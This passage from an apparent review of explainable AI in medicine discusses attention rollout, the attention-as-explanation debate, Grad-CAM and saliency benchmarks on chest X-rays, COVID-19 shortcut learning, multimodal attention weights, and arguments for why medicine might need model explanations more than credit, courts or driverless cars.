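Self-attention takes its queries, keys and values from the same set of tokens. Cross-attention takes its queries from one set and its keys and values from another, which makes it a natural way to combine modalities. For the memory-clinic patient, the query could come from her ε4 count, and the keys and values from patches of her MRI. The weights would show which parts of the scan the model combined with her genotype.

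The attention weights on the scan's patches would not show how much the scan mattered, because they add up to 1 whether the scan is full of information or blank. Transformers also normally add the result of attention to the previous vector, through a residual connection. If the genotype token starts at 3 and the scan adds 0.2, the new value is 3.2, and about 94% of it comes from the genotype. If the scan adds 20, most of the new value comes from the scan, but the attention map could look identical.

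### Following attention through the layers

After the first layer, each token already contains information from others. A large weight on the "hippocampus" token in layer 10 may therefore reflect information that originally came from somewhere else. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original inputs. It averages the heads in each layer and adjusts for the residual connection:

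A = 0.5W + 0.5I

W is the table of attention weights, and I is a table that assigns each token entirely to itself. Rollout then multiplies together the adjusted tables from all the layers.

Suppose a two-layer model has one token that starts as the scan and one that starts as the clinical table, and makes its prediction from the scan token. In the last layer, the scan token gives a weight of 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to the table token. After the adjustment, these become 0.6 and 0.4. In the first layer, the adjusted weights were 0.8 scan and 0.2 table for the scan token, and 0.1 scan and 0.9 table for the table token. Rollout adds up the routes:

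- **Scan:** 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52
- **Table:** 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48

The last layer's raw weights suggest that the table dominates, while rollout suggests that the two are about equal.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. The improvement was much smaller on a model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. For that model, they compared both methods with gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. The correlation was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

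Rollout still uses only the attention weights, so it ignores the size of the values. It also assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally in every layer, although the split was 94 to 6 in the genotype example. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as describing how information would spread under that approximation, not what happens inside the model.

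Rollout also does not depend on which answer one wants to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. If a model detects both pneumonia and an enlarged heart, rollout would produce the same map for both. Rollout has a further problem with models that generate text, because each token can draw only on earlier ones. *AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to one such model that also read images, and found large false highlights on the last two image patches.

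### The dispute over whether attention explains

The best-known criticism of attention as an explanation predates rollout and concerns recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested this on a range of language tasks. Two used hospital discharge summaries, one to detect whether a patient had a diagnosis code for diabetes and the other to distinguish acute from chronic anaemia.

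Attention and gradients agreed only weakly, scoring between 0.38 and 0.47 on the two hospital tasks, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means an identical ranking. Attention agreed about as weakly with the results of removing one word at a time. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processed each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. They suggested that the recurrent network weakened agreement by mixing information between words before attention is applied. Transformers also mix information between tokens, so the same concern applies to them.

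Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights without changing the rest of the model. In one negative film review, the model gave the word "waste" a large weight. They found a different set of weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction effectively unchanged. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference. Diabetes was an exception. When a summary indicated that the patient had the disease, moving attention away from the original words did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

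Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on agreement but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using parts that were trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parts and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any real model would produce them. The model has a single output and film reviews average 179 words, so it is unsurprising that many combinations of weights give the same answer.

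They proposed four tests of their own:

- **Is attention needed?** They gave every word an equal weight. Accuracy, measured by the F1 score, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for one set of news articles. If a model does not need attention, its weights cannot explain much.
- **How much do weights vary anyway?** They trained the same model several times from different random starting points. For summaries without diabetes, the weights already varied considerably, which made the altered weights less remarkable.
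- **Are the weights useful elsewhere?** They gave the weights to a simple model that looked at each word in isolation. For diabetes, it scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.753 with the recurrent network's weights.
- **Can a whole model learn different weights?** They trained new models to match the original's predictions while using attention as differently as possible. This worked, although the weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's experiment. When the simple diabetes model used such weights, its score fell to 0.503.

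Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention captures something real about which words matter. They also confirmed that two models can make nearly the same predictions with different attention, and warned researchers against treating the weights as the only faithful explanation of a decision. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both allow that attention may offer a plausible explanation or clues, but neither supports showing a doctor an attention map as proof of what a model used.

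Later work mostly looked for better ways to use the attention weights, such as rollout and Kobayashi and colleagues' vector lengths. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, instead asked whether attention maps improve people's trust in a model and their reliance on it. They concluded from experiments with people that attention cannot serve as an explanation, even though they considered only tasks where it agreed well with other measures of importance. This result doesn't show whether attention maps are faithful to the model, because it is about users' reactions.

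### Grad-CAM

The inner layers of a convolutional network produce feature maps, which are small grids showing how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM combines these grids into one heatmap for a chosen diagnosis:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Here Aᵏ is feature map k, Z is the number of cells in its grid, and y is the network's logit for the diagnosis. The first line calculates how much the logit would rise, on average, if the pattern became slightly stronger. The second multiplies each feature map by its number from the first line, adds the maps together and uses ReLU to replace negative results with zero.

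Suppose one feature map detects cloudiness and has an α of 2, while another detects sharp rib edges and has an α of −1. In a cell where their values are 0.6 and 0.4, the heatmap shows 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is evidence for pneumonia. In a cell where they are 0.1 and 0.9, the sum is −0.7 but the heatmap shows 0, so a radiologist wouldn't see that this cell counted against pneumonia.

Grad-CAM heatmaps are coarse because they usually come from the last convolutional layer, where the grid is smallest. ResNet-50, a common network, reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a small lung nodule may occupy only part of one cell. Software then stretches and smooths the grid to fit the original image, which is why the coloured area has smooth edges. If a network takes several MRI sequences as channels of one image, a single heatmap also cannot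 show which sequence mattered.

### Early tests of heatmaps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's trained settings with random ones, layer by layer, which destroyed its ability to classify images. A heatmap that explains the network should then change completely. Grad-CAM heatmaps did, but heatmaps from some other methods, including Guided Backpropagation, stayed much the same because those methods were mostly tracing edges in the image. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, since a heatmap can depend on the network's settings and still be wrong about which parts of the image the network used.

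Two studies then compared heatmaps with radiologists' markings on chest X-rays. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2021) tested eight methods on X-rays of pneumonia and collapsed lungs. The tests measured how well the heatmaps located the disease, whether they changed when the network's settings were randomised, and whether they stayed consistent between separately trained networks. Every method failed at least one test. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven methods on ten conditions. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven located disease less accurately than radiologists, especially when the abnormality was small or had a complex shape.

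Neither comparison could fully show whether a poor match was the fault of the heatmap or the model. For example, a faithful heatmap for one of the pneumonia networks that relied on metal tokens would highlight the tokens and miss the area the radiologist outlined.

### The 2026 chest X-ray benchmark

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tried to solve this problem by keeping only cases in which the model could be shown to use the marked region. They studied vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. They chose open models because many explanation methods need access to a model's internal values. The six models were two from the Qwen2.5-VL family, two from Gemma 3, and two versions of MedGemma, which is trained on medical data.

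They started with 6,170 questions from three collections of chest X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around abnormalities. Each question had the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" A question then had to pass three checks for each model:

1. The model answered correctly.
2. When image-editing software removed the finding from the expert's box, the model changed its answer.
3. When the software edited the rest of the image instead, the model kept its answer.

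Only about 5% of the combinations of question and model passed, leaving 1,880 cases in which the model answered directly and 2,060 in which it reasoned step by step first. On questions from the ImaGenome collection, Gemma3-4B answered about 85% correctly, but only 3% passed all three checks. MedGemma-4B answered 58% correctly, and 20% passed. The questions asked about findings that experts had marked as present, so a model that tended to answer yes would often be right without using the marked region. Some cases may also have failed because the model drew on evidence both inside and outside that region.

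Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing methods and their own new method, MedFocus. They converted each heatmap into boxes and compared these with the expert's. Precision is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the expert's box, and recall is the share of the expert's box that the method highlighted. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The table gives the results for direct answers, as percentages averaged over the six models.

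| Method | How it finds the region | IoU, ImaGenome | IoU, VinDr-CXR | IoU, PadChest-GR | Precision, ImaGenome | Recall, ImaGenome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Weights from one selected head | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 | 48.2 | 19.1 |
| Attention rollout | Weights multiplied across layers | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 12.7 | 3.3 |
| LRP | Relevance passed back through layers | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 22.6 | 6.8 |
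| Gradient-weighted attention | Attention multiplied by gradients | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 39.3 | 99.9 |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps weighted by gradients | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 | 44.8 | 80.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | A refined version of Grad-CAM | 30.5 | 7.4 | 18.3 | 44.4 | 65.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients added up from a baseline image | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 46.4 | 13.5 |
| Prompting | The model gives coordinates when asked | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 15.2 | 17.7 |
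| Prompting with MedSAM | The model names a region, and software outlines it | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 | 46.6 | 74.6 |
| Occlusion | Small patches blacked out in turn | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 | 60.3 | 36.7 |
| RISE | Random sets of patches blacked out | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 | 50.4 | 24.2 |
| MedFocus | Whole anatomical regions blacked out | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 64.7 | 80.1 |

None of the 11 existing methods reliably found the region the model had used. Gradient-weighted attention had the highest IoU among them on ImaGenome, but its recall was almost 100% and its precision was almost equal to its IoU. A box around nearly the whole X-ray would produce the same pattern. Rollout, which had done well on verbs, came last on all three collections.

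Part of the poor performance came from the conversion to boxes, which kept only the brightest tenth of each heatmap. When the researchers tuned this cut-off for three methods, the average IoU rose from 14.0 to 25.3 for a single attention head, from 13.2 to 26.4 for Integrated Gradients and from 20.4 to 25.8 for occlusion. MedFocus averaged 37.9 without any cut-off. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of many methods. On ImaGenome, Grad-CAM++ fell from 30.5 to 23.7, while MedFocus fell only from 54.3 to 53.0.

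MedFocus divides the X-ray into 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart. It blacks out each region, and some pairs of regions, and selects the region or pair whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's original answer. Blacking out an area of the same size elsewhere in the image had a much smaller effect. The method takes 1.65 seconds per case, compared with 0.53 for Grad-CAM and 2.64 for occlusion.

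The comparison somewhat favours MedFocus. The benchmark defines the right answer by editing regions and checking how the output changes, which is close to how MedFocus works. MedFocus also takes its list of regions from ImaGenome, where it did best. On VinDr-CXR it led occlusion by only 1.2 points and was less precise; a lung-sized region is too large to mark a small abnormality.

The benchmark covers only chest X-rays and yes-or-no questions that the model answered correctly, although a doctor may most need an explanation when the model is wrong. The checks establish that the model needed the marked region, but it may also have used other areas, and any method's heatmap loses points for correctly showing them. This could explain some of the low precision, but not why some methods missed most of the expert's box.

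### Reading attention as the importance of a modality

Some designers of multimodal systems add up attention weights to show how much each modality mattered. Eye disease is a common setting for this because ophthalmology is one of the two specialties where multimodal AI has developed most strongly, according to *Multimodal Integration in Health Care* (Hao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). *Multi-Modal Multi-Instance Learning for Retinal Disease Recognition* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes MM-MIL, which combines a colour photograph of the retina with 12 cross-sectional scans made by optical coherence tomography (OCT). The study's data covered 1,206 examinations of 836 people.

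MM-MIL converts each image into a vector, gives each vector an attention weight and adds up the weighted vectors. All the weights add up to 1. Li and colleagues describe the sum of the photograph's weights as the photograph's importance, and the sum of the OCT scans' weights as OCT's importance.

These sums depend on how many images each modality supplies. If every image had the same weight, one photograph among 12 scans would receive 1/13 of the total, or 8%. Li and colleagues found that the scans dominated training, so they turned the photograph into 12 images by cropping and mirroring it. With equal weights, the photograph would then receive 50%, although the 12 images contain no new information about the patient. In a version of the system with one attention head, the extra images raised average precision, a measure of how well it ranked patients by disease, from 0.787 to 0.810.

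Treating the sums as measures of importance also assumes that a unit of attention has the same effect in both modalities. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by normalising the vectors to a similar scale. But the prediction layer may still respond more strongly to one modality's features than to the other's.

Some evidence suggests that the weights are meaningful. The full version of MM-MIL has four attention heads. The head that gave the photograph the most weight did well on diabetic retinopathy, which damages blood vessels that are easier to see in a photograph. A head that gave the photograph much less weight was the worst at detecting this disease. This supports a rough comparison between heads, but it does not show that a weight of 60% means the photograph supplied 60% of a particular patient's prediction.

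A newer system, SCOUT, uses gates, which are learned weights that control how much of each source passes through. Singh, Kapse and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Context-aware Modality Fusion Transformer (SCOUT)*, designed it to write pathology reports from microscope slides. It has three streams of information: small patches of tissue, a summary of the whole slide, and a list of diagnostic concepts. For each word of the report, SCOUT applies cross-attention to each stream separately and then combines the results using the gates:

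αₘ = exp(zₘ/τ) / Σ exp(zₘ′/τ)

Here zₘ is the network's score for stream m, τ is a learned number that controls how evenly the weights are spread, and the sum runs over the three streams. SCOUT repeats this calculation for every feature of every word. On one test set, the average gate weights for most cases were about 0.50 to 0.60 for patches, 0.25 to 0.31 for concepts and 0.14 to 0.22 for the whole slide.

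All three streams come from the same slide image, with the concepts inferred by software, although Singh and colleagues call them modalities. The streams also overlap because SCOUT creates its slide and concept streams by adjusting the patch features, so some of the weight on "concepts" reflects information from the patches. Singh and colleagues warn that the gates show how the model allocates weight internally and are not causal explanations of its predictions.

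A version of SCOUT trained with patches alone scored 0.728 for matching the wording of real reports, compared with 0.780 for the full system. The other two streams improved the score by about 7%, although they received between 40% and 50% of the gate weight. The two percentages can differ because the gate weights show how the finished model mixes its streams, while the retrained version shows how well a model can do without two of them.

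## The case that medicine needs explanations more than other fields do

Attributions, attention maps and heatmaps have faults, but people still demand explanations in medicine. Most who defend this demand argue only that medicine needs explanations. They rarely test the separate claim that medicine needs them more than banks, courts or driverless cars do.

### Consent and accountability

In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) consider software that advises doctors on diagnosis and treatment, beginning with informed consent. Before an MRI scan, a patient doesn't need to know every detail of how the scanner works, but her doctor has to tell her the core principles and the risks. They argue that a doctor cannot do the same for an opaque model. If the patient later learns that such a model produced a recommendation and asks for its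 reasons, the doctor cannot give any.

Another argument is that patients need to know what a model is designed to achieve. A model built to maximise survival may recommend a treatment that a patient would refuse because she cares more about avoiding suffering. Unless she and her doctor can see which factors the model weighs, they cannot tell whether its advice fits her values.

Patient consent is a good reason to document a model clearly, but a weaker reason to calculate SHAP values for every patient. Amann and colleagues say that doctors should at least be able to explain what a model takes in, what it produces and how it learned from examples. A doctor could explain all of this about a completely opaque network, and a developer can state that a model is optimised for survival without explaining any single prediction.

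Amann and colleagues' argument about accountability applies more directly to individual predictions. Even a well-tested model makes mistakes, some because medical data contain random errors and others because a patient differs from the people in the training data. When a doctor disagrees with the model, she has to decide which of them is wrong. An explanation lets her check whether the factors behind the prediction make medical sense. Amann and colleagues expect this to help mostly with systematic errors, because random ones are much harder to spot. Without an explanation, the doctor may follow the model to protect herself from blame.

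Amann and colleagues expect more explanation of AI than of laboratory tests, at least for riskier uses. They accept that doctors already rely on tests whose chemistry they understand in general, even though they cannot explain why one patient's result came out as it did. But explanations of individual predictions are available for AI, they argue, and leaving them out would knowingly weaken a doctor's ability to catch mistakes. They conclude that good performance is enough only where no explanation is possible. This reasoning depends on the explanation being faithful, since a misleading one could persuade a doctor to accept the model's mistake.

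### Control over the machine

A clinical trial measures how well a model works under the conditions of the trial. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that trials are not enough to keep AI under human control. Models can be biased against some groups of patients, become unreliable when the data change, and depend on patterns unrelated to disease. Hospitals can also adopt them quickly and widely. Cinà and colleagues therefore want closer oversight of AI than of other medical interventions, and they see explanations as one way to provide it.

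They think thorough evaluation should be the default, and that explanations can make it more efficient but should not replace trials. Developers could discard a medically implausible model before paying for a trial, and researchers could learn which patient characteristics to balance between trial groups. Once a model is in use, clinicians who see strange reasons for individual predictions could report a fault that affects many patients.

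Critics of this view often compare opaque models with effective drugs that nobody can fully explain. Cinà and colleagues answer that an X-ray machine is a closer comparison. Hospitals allow only specialists to operate one, because its users have to understand how it can fail. This is a good argument for training doctors in the weaknesses of AI, but less clearly one for explaining each prediction, since radiographers do not receive an explanation of each image.

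Their case is also stronger for some kinds of data than for others. If an explanation singles out a patient's glucose and body mass index, a doctor knows what those numbers mean and can judge whether they are relevant. But a doctor who sees a heatmap highlighting the patient's kidney doesn't know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. For a model that combines a scan with a health record, a doctor could therefore check the explanation's account of the record more easily than its account of the scan.

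Cinà and colleagues became more cautious between their 2022 preprint and the version published under the same title in 2025. They called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control" in the preprint, but "a useful tool" in the published version. In the preprint, they also stated that developers discard the vast majority of models before testing because explanations show them to be implausible. In the published version, they say only that this may happen. In both versions, they accept that the techniques may not be mature enough for guidelines to make them a firm requirement.

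### Critical engagement

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, ask what doctors themselves gain from knowing a model's reasons, whereas most writers on this subject ask what doctors owe their patients. The paper uses "critical engagement" to mean that a doctor treats a model somewhat like a colleague, examining its reasons and comparing them with her own before deciding whether to change her mind.

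In one of their examples, a doctor plans to give treatment X, but a model recommends treatment Y, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into it and finds that people of this ethnicity have a higher genetic risk of a disease she had overlooked, so she changes her plan. If the model had made a mistake about ethnicity, she could have noticed that too.

In a second example, the model is more accurate than doctors but gives no reasons. If the doctor keeps to treatment X, she knowingly makes what is probably the worse choice. Switching to Y may be better for this patient, but she would be abandoning her own judgement without learning what was wrong with it, so she would have nothing to apply to the next patient.

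Lim and colleagues also cite a case in which researchers learned from a model. It predicted outcomes for patients whose hearts had stopped and who were treated with a machine that circulates and oxygenates the blood. In some groups of patients, the model linked the outcome to creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for deciding who should receive the treatment.

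A model's reasons may make no sense to a doctor. Lim and colleagues discuss an invented patient, Hal, for whom a model recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy, partly because he likes badminton. They suggest that badminton may stand for an active life, and that his doctor could use it to start a conversation about what he values. But the doctor would be supplying that meaning herself. The model might have picked up a coincidence in its training data, and she couldn't find out from the conversation.

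Lim and colleagues see a similar danger in asking a language model to write justifications for another model's advice. They compare this to a doctor who hires a skilled speaker to defend everything she decides, so they count a post hoc explanation as transparent only if it closely matches how the model works. They take no position on whether such a match is possible for the models most worth using. Judging by the chest X-ray benchmark described earlier, many current heatmaps would probably not meet this condition.

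They conclude that critical engagement is only one reason to prefer a transparent model, and that a hospital may still choose an opaque one that is more accurate. They add that in an emergency, an explanation may not be worth the time needed to study it.

### Why a less accurate model might help patients more

The philosopher Alex John London has called a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice", because patients may die from the extra errors. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a blanket preference for accuracy could be just as harmful. A prediction helps a patient only if someone uses it well, and people often reject a model's advice after seeing it make even a small mistake. The paper cites research suggesting that experts are especially likely to do this, and that people do it more when a system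 seems opaque to them.

A hypothetical example shows how this could reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose doctors working alone make the right decision for 80 of every 100 patients. An opaque model is right for 92, but doctors follow it for only 40% of patients, chosen roughly at random, and use their own judgement for the rest. They then make the right decision for about 85 patients (0.4 × 92 + 0.6 × 80 = 84.8). A clearer model is right for only 88, but doctors follow it for 90% of patients, so they make the right decision for about 87 (0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 80 = 87.2).

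The result depends on how much more often doctors follow the clearer model. If they followed the opaque model for more than 60% of patients, it would give the better result. Hatherley and colleagues show that the reversal is possible, but they give no clinical case in which it has happened. Experiments with clinicians, which a later section covers, are a better guide to how doctors respond to explanations.

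Hatherley and colleagues also point out that accuracy is not always what clinicians want most. In a study of pathologists, some wanted software to be as accurate as possible, while others just wanted it to flag suspicious areas for them to examine. The second group might care more about knowing why the software had flagged an area than about a small gain in accuracy.

Hatherley and colleagues argue mainly for models that are clear from the start, and their argument does not support adding a heatmap to an opaque network. They doubt post hoc explanations because these are approximations, which add their own uncertainty to the model's. In their example, a model classifies a breast scan as high risk. A doctor who disagrees has little reason to change her mind, even if the heatmap highlights an area that looks relevant.

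### The COVID-19 models that learned the wrong signs

The best evidence that explanations can reveal hidden errors comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that these networks had learned to recognise where an image came from. Developers had often taken all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, would predict the disease perfectly.

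DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way. Their positive images were 408 X-rays from 262 patients, taken from scientific papers and websites, and their negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

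The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting less of a problem because the positive and negative images came from the same region. These networks also did well on images from their own sources and badly on images from other sources. Simpler models had the same weakness, and it remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on them.

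To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues first made heatmaps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the letters marking left and right, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed letters and changed the borders of the images.

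Neither result proved that the letters affected the predictions, so the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. This changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of an image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position as a clue.

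The study supports both testing and explanation. High accuracy on images from the original sources hid the fault. Testing at other hospitals showed that something was wrong, and the explanations suggested what it was. The edited images then confirmed part of this.

DeGrave and colleagues argue that external tests can also miss such faults. They found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in images from both sources. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 in both places, a network that used sex as a clue would stay fairly accurate at the new hospital without detecting any disease. They conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics.

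DeGrave and Janizek's evidence supports giving explanations to people who audit models more than to doctors treating one patient. In an article from their university (Allen School, 2021), Janizek said that a model might appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only when one looks at many. A doctor usually sees one patient's heatmap at a time. DeGrave said in the same article that these models were probably used rarely or never in clinics, so the study does not show that they harmed patients.

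Researchers have since found more signs of the problem. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) used two heatmap methods on a network's correct predictions for patients in Leeds. The maps consistently highlighted medically relevant areas, but one method also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and written labels. The study describes these only as possible shortcuts, which is sensible because some heatmap methods mainly trace edges.

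### When the scan and the blood tests disagree

Models that combine several modalities give doctors a further reason to ask for explanations. Cinà and colleagues describe a patient whose CT scan shows a mass that looks like an infection, but whose blood tests show no rise in the usual markers. Doctors deal with such conflicts by considering how reliable each result is for that patient. Cinà and colleagues use the case to show how a doctor might weigh an AI's explanation against other evidence. The case also shows what can go wrong when a single model has already combined the scan and the blood tests.

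Suppose the scan alone would justify 4 to 1 odds of infection, a probability of 80%. Suppose also that normal blood tests are four times as common in patients without an infection as in patients with one. If the two results are otherwise independent, normal blood tests should reduce the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

- If the model followed only the scan and reports 80%, the doctor should take the blood tests into account herself and lower the estimate to 50%.
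- If the model has already used the blood tests and reports 50%, she should leave the estimate alone. Lowering it again would give odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, because she would have counted the same evidence twice.

A clinician needs to know what the blood tests contributed to a model's prediction before she can combine that prediction with her own judgement. She can't learn this from a list of the model's inputs, because blood tests can be on the list and have almost no effect on the prediction.

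She may also have information that the model lacks. If the patient takes a drug that suppresses the immune system, normal blood tests are weaker evidence against an infection. She then has a good reason to override a low risk estimate based on those tests, but the drug matters much less if the estimate came from the scan.

This is one of the best arguments for explaining multimodal models, because the explanation would change a specific decision. But it requires a tool that can measure how much each modality contributed to one patient's prediction. The usual combination of a heatmap for the scan and SHAP values for the blood tests does not do this, and an inaccurate measure could lead the doctor into the errors it was supposed to prevent.

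### Comparing medicine with credit, courts and cars

None of these authors compares medicine with other fields in any detail. Amann and colleagues state that transparency has to meet higher standards in health care than in public administration, but don't develop the comparison. Lim and colleagues leave other fields outside the scope of their paper. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that some of their points apply beyond health care, and their example of an accurate, understandable model predicts whether offenders will commit another crime.

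Some of the medical arguments also apply elsewhere. Amann and colleagues mention a non-medical classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, which is the same kind of fault as relying on the letters on an X-ray. The table compares four fields on matters that affect how useful an explanation would be. The car is assumed to have no human driver ready to take over.

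| | Medicine | Consumer credit | Criminal justice | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm from an error | Death or lasting injury | Unaffordable debt, or no loan for a home | Wrongful detention, or a crime by someone released | Death or lasting injury |
| Can it be reversed? | Often not | Often, at a cost | Release is possible, but the lost time is not recoverable | Often not |
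| Who answers for the decision? | Usually a clinician | The lender | Usually a judge or police officer | The manufacturer or operator |
| Is there time to read an explanation? | Usually, but often not in emergencies | Yes | Usually | Only afterwards |
| When do errors show? | Within minutes or after years, and sometimes never | After months or years for loans, and rarely for refusals | After months or years for people released, and rarely for people detained | Immediately for crashes |

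Mistakes can be as severe in other fields as in medicine, although severity is the most common reason for treating medicine as special. A driverless car can kill someone, and a court can imprison someone for years. Severity also doesn't show that an explanation would help. When a car has to brake within a second, nobody has time to read an explanation, although investigators may need one after a crash. A team treating a stroke also has little time, while a memory clinic may have weeks to consider a forecast.

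A better reason is that a clinician answers for the decision. Clinicians can examine the patient, order another test or reject the advice, so an explanation reaches someone who can act on it. Lenders can fully automate a refusal, and a driverless car has no driver who could act on an explanation. But judges also answer for their decisions and have other evidence to consider, so this argument applies about as well to criminal justice as to medicine.

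A clinician's involvement can also weaken the patient's legal protection. Ankolekar, in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (2026), notes that European data protection law gives people safeguards against decisions "based solely on automated processing". Because a clinician usually makes the final decision, patients may fall outside those safeguards. Their protection then depends on a clinician who may not understand how the model reached its output either.

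Explanations are more valuable when feedback is slow, because people cannot wait to see whether a model was right. A forecast of dementia may take years to check. If doctors treat a patient because of a high predicted risk and she stays well, they may never know whether the treatment worked or the prediction was wrong. Courts and lenders face the same difficulty, because they cannot observe whether a detained person would have committed a crime if released, or whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

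### What members of the public prefer

One study put this comparison to members of the public, and its results count against the idea that medicine needs explanations most. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer, Riste and colleagues ran two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 people who heard from experts for five days. Jurors chose between three systems. The first gave full explanations but was less accurate than human experts, the second gave partial explanations and was as accurate as the experts, and the third gave no explanations but was more accurate than the experts. The table shows how many of the 36 jurors chose each system.

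| Decision | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate | Found an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching a donor kidney | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Dealing with an offender | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and avoiding failed transplants. In the cases about job applicants and offenders, jurors wanted these people to learn how to improve their prospects, and worried more about biased data. They also doubted that there was one "best person for the job", so accuracy mattered less to them.

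The juries' verdicts do not settle whether medicine needs explanations more than other fields do. The witnesses in the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney, while those in the other cases were people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff. The study also fixed the trade-off between accuracy and explainability in advance, although a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one. And jurors considered what patients should receive, while Lim and colleagues are concerned with what doctors need. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred explainable AI, but they did not have to give up any accuracy for it.

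### The duty to explain a refusal of credit

US credit law is the most serious problem for the claim that medicine needs explanations more than other fields. As van der Veer and colleagues note, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone a loan. Its implementing regulation requires them to state the principal reasons, and telling applicants that their credit score was too low is not enough. This duty to explain an individual decision is firmer than any that applies to most medical AI, although a wrong diagnosis can do far more harm than a refused loan.

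Defenders of the medical view can answer that the legal duties lawmakers have imposed don't show where the need is greatest. Amann and colleagues expected medical rules to become more precise. The credit rule also protects applicants whose interests may conflict with the lender's and who may have no other way to discover a mistake in their files or signs of discrimination. That purpose is less prominent in medicine, where a patient normally has a doctor who is supposed to act in her interests and can question the model for her.

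Credit applicants and doctors therefore need different explanations. An applicant needs reasons she can challenge, even if she has never heard of the model. A doctor needs to know whether the model has overlooked something or already used the evidence in front of her. The case for medicine is strongest when a doctor has time to investigate, has her own evidence about the patient and will not find out soon whether the prediction was right. The memory clinic fits this description well, but an emergency stroke team does not. A judge deciding whether to release someone may need an explanation as much as the memory clinic does.

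## The case for testing models instead of explaining them

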